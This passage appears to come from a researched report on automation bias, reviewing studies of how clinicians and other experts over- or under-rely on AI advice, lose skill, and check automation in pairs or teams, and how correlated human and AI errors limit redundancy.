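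These explanations lead to different predictions. If she wants to save effort, she should agree with the software more often when she is short of time. If the software's authority sways her, the same number from a colleague should influence her less. If self-doubt is the cause, experienced pathologists should defer to it less often. If the problem is anchoring, forming her own estimate first should help.

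### Advice as a weighted average

A simple model treats the final estimate as a mixture of the two opinions:

*final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate*

The weight of advice, *w*, is the distance a person moved towards the AI's estimate divided by the distance between the two original estimates. It is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. With a weight of 0.44, the pathologist arrives at 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or 28.8%, and orders the wrong test. Any weight above 0.25 takes her past the threshold. Earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

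How far she should move depends on how accurate each party is. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the AI a weight of

*best w = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (AI's error)²]*

where each error is a standard deviation. Suppose that hers is 15 percentage points and the AI's is 10. The best weight is then 225/325, or 0.69. If a malfunction triples the AI's error to 30 points, the best weight drops to 0.20, but she will go on using the old one until she notices. The table shows the error of her final estimates:

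| Weight on the AI | AI working normally | AI malfunctioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.10 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.44 | 9.5 | 15.6 |
| 0.69 | 8.3 | 21.2 |

A pathologist who gives a good AI's advice the weight that works best on ordinary days will still sometimes make an error by following it. Once the AI fails, that weight makes her about 40% less accurate than she would be working alone. Following wrong advice is therefore not always a sign of bias, just as missing a failure is not always a sign of complacency. It is automation bias only if she gives the advice more weight than that.

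### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

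These drops overstate the harm, because the higher figures include any help that readers got from right suggestions. The AI also made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do, and no patient depended on the answers. But the very experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so experience only partly protected them.

The earlier study of breast-screening readers could not show how many of the shared misses the readers would have caught alone, but a smaller study that Sánchez reviews did measure unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers in the United Kingdom's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers' misses on these cancers were omission errors, since the AI had marked nothing.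 The examinations included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in routine screening.

Wrong advice from chatbots has similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

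Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained an error, so if the whole loss came from those cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. As in the mammogram experiment, the comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap is help that the flawed-advice group did not get. All the physicians in the trial had been trained, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

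Wrong advice can mislead people even when the task is easy. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images made up of dark and light cells. Those with a biased AI made errors on images with a 40/60 mix and almost none on the others. Saving effort is a weak explanation, because participants could check the AI's advice just by looking at the image.

Clinicians have also made such errors with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

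### How much agreement is coincidence

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently, since the same cases tend to be hard for both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor its output.

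When the AI displayed a wrong suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctor's diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), so doctors would probably have made most of the matching diagnoses without seeing the suggestion. The adjusted difference of 17 points was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09). Its confidence interval ranged from about 3 points fewer matches with the suggestion displayed to 37 points more, so the trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one.

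In the same data, when the AI was right, doctors agreed with 73 of the 89 suggestions they saw (82%) and 47 of the 73 they did not see (64%). Showing the advice raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when the AI was right and about 17 when it was wrong. This suggests the doctors moved towards the AI's advice without being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, although with so few consultations the similarity between the two increases could be chance.

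They still benefited, because the AI was right more often than wrong. The share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct rose from 62% to 75% after adjustment. On the easiest quarter of cases, however, doctors did about 8 points worse with the AI. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the system, so an independent replication would be useful.

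The tissue-sample study by Rosbach and colleagues lacks such a comparison. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI. The AI, a real detection program, was accurate on about half of the images. With its help, the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

Participants crossed the 25% threshold to side with the AI in 67 of 560 estimates. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one, even though the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

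The study reports the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, but this is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the AI was right. People who were right when the AI was wrong must have given in at a higher rate. However, some participants would have crossed the threshold on a second look even without AI, for instance by changing 24% to 26%, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this.

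In this study, a statistical model gave a weight of 0.55 to participants' own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's, which is the weight used in the pathologist's case. The 0.44 may be too high for a similar reason. People who looked at the same image again would tend to move closer to the answer of any reasonably accurate AI, even if they never saw that answer.

### Haste, labels and experience

Time pressure increased reliance, as the effort explanation predicts. Participants in the tissue study judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown, and the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the estimates in those cases missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, this difference in error is only suggestive. A countdown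 also differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from a long list of cases.

Evidence on authority is mixed. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. These physicians seem to have had trouble rejecting wrong advice from any source, so removing the AI label would not have helped them.

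Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as an AI's or a person's. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and that some saw work that deserved an eight and others saw work that deserved a two, with a suggested mark of five in both cases. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the gap between the teacher's revised mark and the fair one was 22% larger if the suggestion was labelled as an AI's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

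That is a relative difference, so we can't tell from it how many marks the students lost. Still, the result shows that a label alone can change how thoroughly experts correct an error. AI's authority may matter more when the answer looks like arithmetic, which people expect machines to get right, than when it is a diagnosis.

In the tissue study, more experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This is consistent with self-doubt as a reason for relying on AI. But participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A pathologist's confidence in a final answer is therefore a poor guide to whether she reached it independently, because that confidence may have come from the AI.

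Distrust does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice either. In a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI's advice on 21 written cases, and the advice was wrong in 11. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them (374 of 748), compared with 84% of the right ones. In signal detection terms, this is a d′ of about 1, so they could tell right from wrong advice only moderately well.

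They also learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for following its wrong advice. Participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials, and the AI was wrong half the time, which few hospitals would accept. Even so, a team should not assume that staff who express healthy scepticism in a survey override bad advice.

### Experts who ignore good advice

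Other experts mostly ignore AI advice. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They rated 24 sets of skin lesion images on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 sets.

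In 1,384 judgements the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but only 139 of these ended in a correct answer. In another 569 the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487. Rejecting good advice left 1,245 errors uncorrected, while accepting bad advice created 82. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, but would have been 79% if they had always copied the AI.

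The scoring slightly exaggerates the dermatologists' stubbornness. It counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion got no credit. But the average weight of advice was only about 0.1. As the table above shows, someone with that weight is barely affected by a malfunction and barely benefits from a working AI.

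The dermatologists had just marked their own rating on the scale and could still see it when the AI's rating appeared. The participants in the tissue study had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and they gave the AI about four times as much weight as the dermatologists did. This difference is consistent with anchoring, if people stick to the first number they have in mind, but the tasks and the AIs also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not protect people from a failing AI.

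Physicians can also ignore chatbots. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, while the chatbot alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access made so little difference. The physicians may have prompted the chatbot badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

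But some physicians do change their answers after AI advice, and their scores improve. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions. After each answer, they could get advice from GPT-4 and revise. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Much of the gain came from one question that only 12% had answered correctly at first. The study shows that physicians will take AI advice, but it used a single case on which the advice was mostly good, so it doesn't show that they can recognise bad advice.

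Field evidence is also less alarming than the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted some consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of assisted doctors from those of unassisted ones, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The test could not show whether they accepted the occasional wrong statement, because that would change few notes.

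Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI can have the same cause: the expert cannot tell when the AI is right, and so can only choose how much to trust it in general. More trust helps when the advice is good and harms when it is bad, and less trust does the reverse. In Rainey, Bond and colleagues' (2025) study of 94 student and qualified radiographers, an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations generally improved accuracy when it was right but not when it was wrong. Telling staff to be more sceptical lowers their trust in the AI overall without improving their ability to distinguish good advice from bad.

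### What the employer wants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow both, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

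In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. People may not fully report their own motives, so these statements are weaker evidence than the choices themselves, but they suggest a cause that the experiments on doctors leave out. A loan officer may recognise that a recommendation is unfair and still accept it because overriding it seems bad for the bank. Of the four conditions of effective oversight, she has the knowledge and the power to intervene but lacks the fitting intention.

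Legal risk can push clinicians to accept or reject AI advice. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Which liability a doctor fears more probably depends on what the hospital has punished before.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

The experts discussed so far had the skill to judge the case alone, whether or not they used it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can erode this skill. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

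According to Bainbridge, operators who only monitor automation get little practice at the work they may have to take over. Skills deteriorate without practice, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. The more reliable the automation, the less often operators practise. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than routine operation.

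Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. A company could therefore see good results for years and credit its system of supervision, when the results depended on skills that new operators were no longer learning.

Unlike the operator of an automated plant, a pathologist who gets advice from an AI still looks at every slide, so she keeps some practice. Her skill may still suffer if she looks at what the AI has marked and stops searching for herself. In the simulated space-capsule experiment, students with the most automated aid struggled to return to manual work, which is a short-term version of this problem. However, those students had just learned the task, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts with years of practice.

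### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most direct evidence on experts is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected adenomas on the screen as the camera passes. In one randomised trial, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%.

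Budzyń's team studied colonoscopies performed without the same kind of AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced it into routine practice. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the procedures, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

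A loss of about a fifth in three months would be serious, but the study's design can't establish that AI caused it. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random to a period with or without AI. The patients who had unassisted procedures after AI was introduced may have differed from those before, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Comparison with a centre that used no AI over the same six months would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

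Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and so searched less actively when none could appear. That habit should fade after a few weeks of unassisted work, or perhaps after a reminder, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study measured detection only once after AI was introduced, so it cannot distinguish between the two. In the heart-sound experiment, unaided accuracy held steady over 40 cases with a failing AI, which suggests that any real loss of skill takes longer than a single session.

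A hospital's average detection rate could rise even if routine AI use weakens its doctors' unaided skill. Suppose that AI raises detection by 9 points when it is on, as in the smaller of the two trial results, and that routine use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Average detection then improves as long as doctors use the AI in more than 40% of procedures. During an outage, however, the doctors would find adenomas in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before routine AI use. If the AI stays on but malfunctions and marks nothing, they may do even worse, because they would take the lack of marks as reassurance.

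Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no second study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after routine use of AI, so it is unknown whether the Polish result holds in other countries or specialties. The Polish study also covered only doctors who had learned to find adenomas before the AI arrived. Bainbridge's warning about the next generation, who will learn with the AI, remains untested in that research.

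## When a second person improves detection and when not

A colleague may catch wrong advice that an expert has accepted, so many organisations have two people check the same case. The second check helps most when both people keep up their effort and tend to miss different things.

### What two checkers can catch

Suppose one operator catches 60% of failures. A second operator with the same skill, working independently, also misses 40%, so both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Together they catch 84%:

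*team detection = 1 − (share the first misses × share the second misses)*

Engineers call adding a second operator redundancy. Suppose one attentive operator catches about 60% of anomalies. If two operators each relax because the other is there, and each catches only 40%, the pair catches 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. That is barely better than one attentive operator and takes two people's time. If each catches less than about 37%, the pair does worse than one attentive operator.

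Shared blind spots also reduce the gain. Suppose that 20 of every 100 failures are too subtle for either operator, and that each independently catches three-quarters of the other 80. Each still catches 60, but together they catch 75, not 84. The general formula, where *m* is the share that each person misses, is

*share both miss = m² + correlation × m × (1 − m)*

In this example, the correlation is 0.375 and both operators miss the same 25% of anomalies. A third operator would add fewer than four catches, and no number of operators could catch more than 80. If the two operators become less attentive and each catches only 40, together they catch 60, as many as one attentive operator.

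People and AI can share blind spots too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where clinicians misdiagnose 9.5% of cases and an AI misdiagnoses 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment that found the same problem in software, where 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

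Measuring the overlap in errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### Two people watching the same automation

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). They loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when everyone does the same work. A related problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because somebody else could also act.

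In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews on simulated flights. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone, and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the gauges and map were always accurate. In the crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and did multiplication problems.

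On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than people alone on either measure. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed. Crew members may have loafed or overlooked the same things, but the experiment did not record who checked what.

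Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) counted the checks directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, ordering chemicals, exchanging coolant and monitoring an automated controller. To verify one of the controller's 144 decisions, participants had to open two readings. Half the participants believed that a partner was monitoring the same controller and that only the team's result would count.

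People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while people with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, partners fully checked an average of 125 different decisions. Two people who each checked 112 would have covered about 137 if their checks were independent. The lost benefit therefore came mostly from each partner checking fewer decisions, not from both checking the same ones. The difference between pairs (125) and individuals (112) was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small, so pairs may still have had a modest advantage.

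*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which the controller did fail, unlike in that experiment. Participants who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback afterwards performed about as well as people working alone, so their teams did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also reports that expecting feedback reduced loafing.

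Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to improve their performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to create accountability experimentally had no significant effect on performance. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful.

### Checking after somebody else

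Partners in the plant experiments worked at the same time, but many organisations have people check one after another, and the first check may come from a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with the defects marked in red. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects were left unmarked.

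Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board, so a manager who measured only search time would not have noticed the difference. The students working after the robot apparently paid less attention to what they saw.

The second check was still useful. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, or 95%. With the 3.3 that the students added, the team found about 98%, assuming the students removed no correct marks. People working alone found about 80%. Loafing caused the team to miss less than one additional defect in 96, but only a person could have caught the defects the team missed.

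Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether it matters if the second person sees the first person's results. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E among similar Fs, a stand-in for finding cancer on a mammogram. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, and participants had to move a small window over each image to sharpen it.

In the blinded experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair, and neither inspector saw the other's marks. Inspectors in pairs did not loaf measurably. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

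In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were perfect until the last quarter, when they stopped even though nine targets remained. Second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine, people working alone found 3.2, and first inspectors found 4.0, but these differences could be due to chance. Pairs found 6.1, or 67%. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9) and raised far fewer false alarms.

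The results differ from those of the plant simulations, perhaps because participants had nothing else to do. Cymek describes two earlier experiments in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw a reliable partner's ratings came to check much less, while those who did not see the ratings kept checking as before. Competing work also made people neglect to monitor reliable automation in the complacency experiments.

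The partner's track record also matters. Cymek cites a study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when following a highly reliable colleague, but not when following a less reliable one. In another study, people told that their partner was very experienced did not loaf, apparently because they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws.

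The wider evidence for double checks is weak. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, and none found two people better than one at detecting errors. The review predates Cymek's 2024 experiments, in which people working alone missed most targets, leaving many for a partner to find. Cymek concludes that a second check is most useful when individuals perform far below the required level, misses are much worse than false alarms, and nobody has competing tasks.

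### Five ways to combine judgements

A team also needs a rule for turning several opinions into one decision. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 10 events, and each person catches 60% of events and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. If everyone works independently and nobody loafs, the rules compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Case readings | Events caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 6.0 | 50 |
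| Two people in parallel or in sequence, and either can raise the alarm | 2,000 | 8.4 | 97 |
| Two blind readers, with a similar third person settling disagreements | about 2,100 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Two blind readers, with an arbiter who is always right | about 2,100 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Majority of five independent votes | 5,000 | 6.8 | 1 |
| A filter, then a responder who must agree | about 1,060 | 3.6 | 2 |

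In **parallel checking**, two people watch at the same time, and either can raise the alarm. This adds no delay, so it suits events that do damage within minutes. It takes twice the staff time and nearly doubles the false alarms. The pair misses only the cases that both people overlook, but these become more common when each person makes less effort because the other is also watching.

In **sequential checking**, one person checks after the other. In theory this gives the same result, but the second check uses some of the available time. The second person can concentrate on what the first marked, which saves effort but makes it easier to miss events the first did not mark. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports figures for breast screening in which either radiologist could recall a woman for further tests. Across 99,013 screens, adding a second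 reader who could not see the first one's decision raised cancers detected from 616 to 698. It also added 530 false positives, or between six and seven for each extra cancer.

Staff may carry out a required double check without checking independently. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and others in which hospital staff complied with more than 90% of required double checks, but only 1% of the checks were truly independent. Independence seems to improve accuracy. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

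In **blind double reading with arbitration**, two people judge each case separately, and a third person or a group settles disagreements. This removes most false alarms but requires extra readings and adds some delay. How many events it catches depends on the arbiter. In the table, a third reader no better than the first two dismisses many events that only one of them saw, while a perfect arbiter keeps them all. If both readers make the same mistake, the case never reaches the arbiter.

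England's breast-screening programme uses arbitration, but some of its centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision (open reading). *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and open reading in 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time in open reading and 69.8% in blind reading. Some open readers were probably following the first reader, which kept disagreements from reaching arbitration.

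After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blind reading and 4.16% with open reading, and found cancer in similar shares, 0.88% and 0.86%. Blind reading seems to avoid some unnecessary recalls without missing more cancers, but centres were not randomly assigned to a method. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres with blind reading, even though they made their decisions before the second reader did, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

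In the Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues describe, which had no arbitration, blind reading detected 83% of cancers and open reading 76%, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Without an arbiter, an extra opinion directly influenced the result, so independent reading had a larger effect on both detection and false alarms.

In **pooled independent voting**, several people answer separately and a rule combines their answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) merged physicians' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Groups of two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own fields.

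Pooling judgments takes many people's time, and the majority can outvote the one person who noticed something. If each person has a 40% chance of seeing an event, a majority of three people will catch only 35% of events. Voting is therefore better suited to a diagnosis that most of the group can work out than to an anomaly that most of them will miss.

**A specialist filter followed by a responder.** One person screens the cases and passes on only the suspicious ones, as remote nurses do for some hospital wards and junior analysts do in security teams. This saves time and removes most false alarms but misses some events, and the team in the table catches fewer events than one person alone. These misses are hard to discover because nobody rechecks the cases the filter rejected. The filter therefore needs a lower threshold for suspicion than the responder would use. The responder may also be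 too ready to agree with the filter, as open readers in England were with their colleagues' recalls.

### Why different errors matter more than extra members

When a group averages its members' numerical estimates, independent errors partly cancel, while shared errors remain. If every member is equally accurate, the error of the average is

*group error = individual error × √[correlation + (1 − correlation) / number of members]*

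*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, combining three models reduces error by only 8% relative to one model, and combining an unlimited number could reduce it by 12%. Combining the forecasts of two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce error by 23% relative to one person.

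Voting among AI models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was not always the most common one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

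Mixed groups of people and models can do better because the two often fail on different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. Mixed groups outperformed individual physicians, individual models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

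Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, but physicians improved the result. Depending on the model, the models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54% of cases. An individual physician named it in 30 to 38% of those cases.

These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and physicians have less to correct with newer ones. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. All five put a wrong diagnosis first in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician did too. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that physicians and AI systems can fail on the same cases. One of the systems was wrong in 27 cases, and at least one of the other four was right in 19 of them, so using several AI systems can also help correct errors if someone can tell which system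 is right.

Groups can lose their diversity of opinion once members see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. An AI therefore gives a poor second opinion if it has already read the clinician's. Similarly, if two clinicians both read the AI's answer first and the AI malfunctions, the same wrong output can mislead them both.

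Training can also make people's errors more alike, though training with AI does not always do so. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, one group that learned with an AI's help became individually more accurate than people who learned without it, but lost slightly more to shared errors when its members formed a committee. Another group, which had AI help on only its first 15 cases, lost the least to shared errors.

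### When somebody notices but says nothing

A second person's discovery helps only if it changes what the team does. Suppose the first operator catches 60% of failures, and the second notices 60% of the rest but reports only half of those. The team then acts on 72% of failures, compared with 84% if the second operator reported everything. In Skitka's experiment, a co-pilot who spotted an unannounced event still had to get the pilot to press the button. The experiment did not measure how often co-pilots failed to do this.

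A second person may stay silent when the first is more senior. A junior nurse who thinks a consultant has accepted a wrong AI recommendation risks embarrassment if she is mistaken, and the consultant's seniority gives her a reason to doubt herself. In interview studies that Cymek cites, staff who double-checked drug doses described deferring to authority, feeling less responsible, and neglecting the check under time pressure. Interviews can't establish how often these things happen.

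Airlines faced the same problem after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe how airlines developed crew resource management, which trains pilots to seek out and use their colleagues' opinions, and how medicine later adopted it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals may ask colleagues for advice less often when an AI's scores or fluent answers give an impression of certainty. That is plausible, but Banks does not measure the effect.

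Unclear responsibility can silence people of equal rank. If two fraud reviewers both notice that an AI has approved an unusual number of payments to new accounts, each may take the other's silence as an independent judgement that the payments are probably fine, even though both are waiting for someone else to act. Even if one of them objects, the payments will continue unless someone on duty has the authority to stop them. Amoei and colleagues recommend naming the people who can pause an AI tool.

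They also recommend sending every disagreement between a clinician and an AI to another clinician who judges the case independently. Because the review is automatic, nobody has to decide whether an objection is worth the trouble. English breast screening gives some evidence that people will contradict a colleague when recording their own verdict is part of the job. When the first reader decided not to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision.

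## Hospital teams that respond to deterioration alerts

A rapid response team is a small group of hospital staff, often including an intensive care nurse, who go to patients on ordinary wards when they start to deteriorate. Many hospitals had these teams before they had predictive software, so researchers can study what the software added.

### Detecting and responding

Somebody has to notice that a patient is getting worse and call the team. The team then has to arrive, work out what is wrong, and treat the patient or arrange a move to intensive care. Medical papers call these two stages the afferent and efferent limbs, after the nerves that carry signals to and from the brain.

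Before predictive models, hospitals relied on vital-signs scores such as NEWS2 to detect deterioration. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cochrane systematic review that concluded these scores and response systems may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths on adult wards.

One possible reason is that losses in the two halves of the system compound. Suppose a score flags 50% of the patients who would otherwise die, staff reach 60% of those in time, and treatment saves 20% of the patients reached. The system then prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%, of deaths, a reduction researchers could easily miss in a trial. Even if the score flagged every such patient, the system would prevent only 12%.

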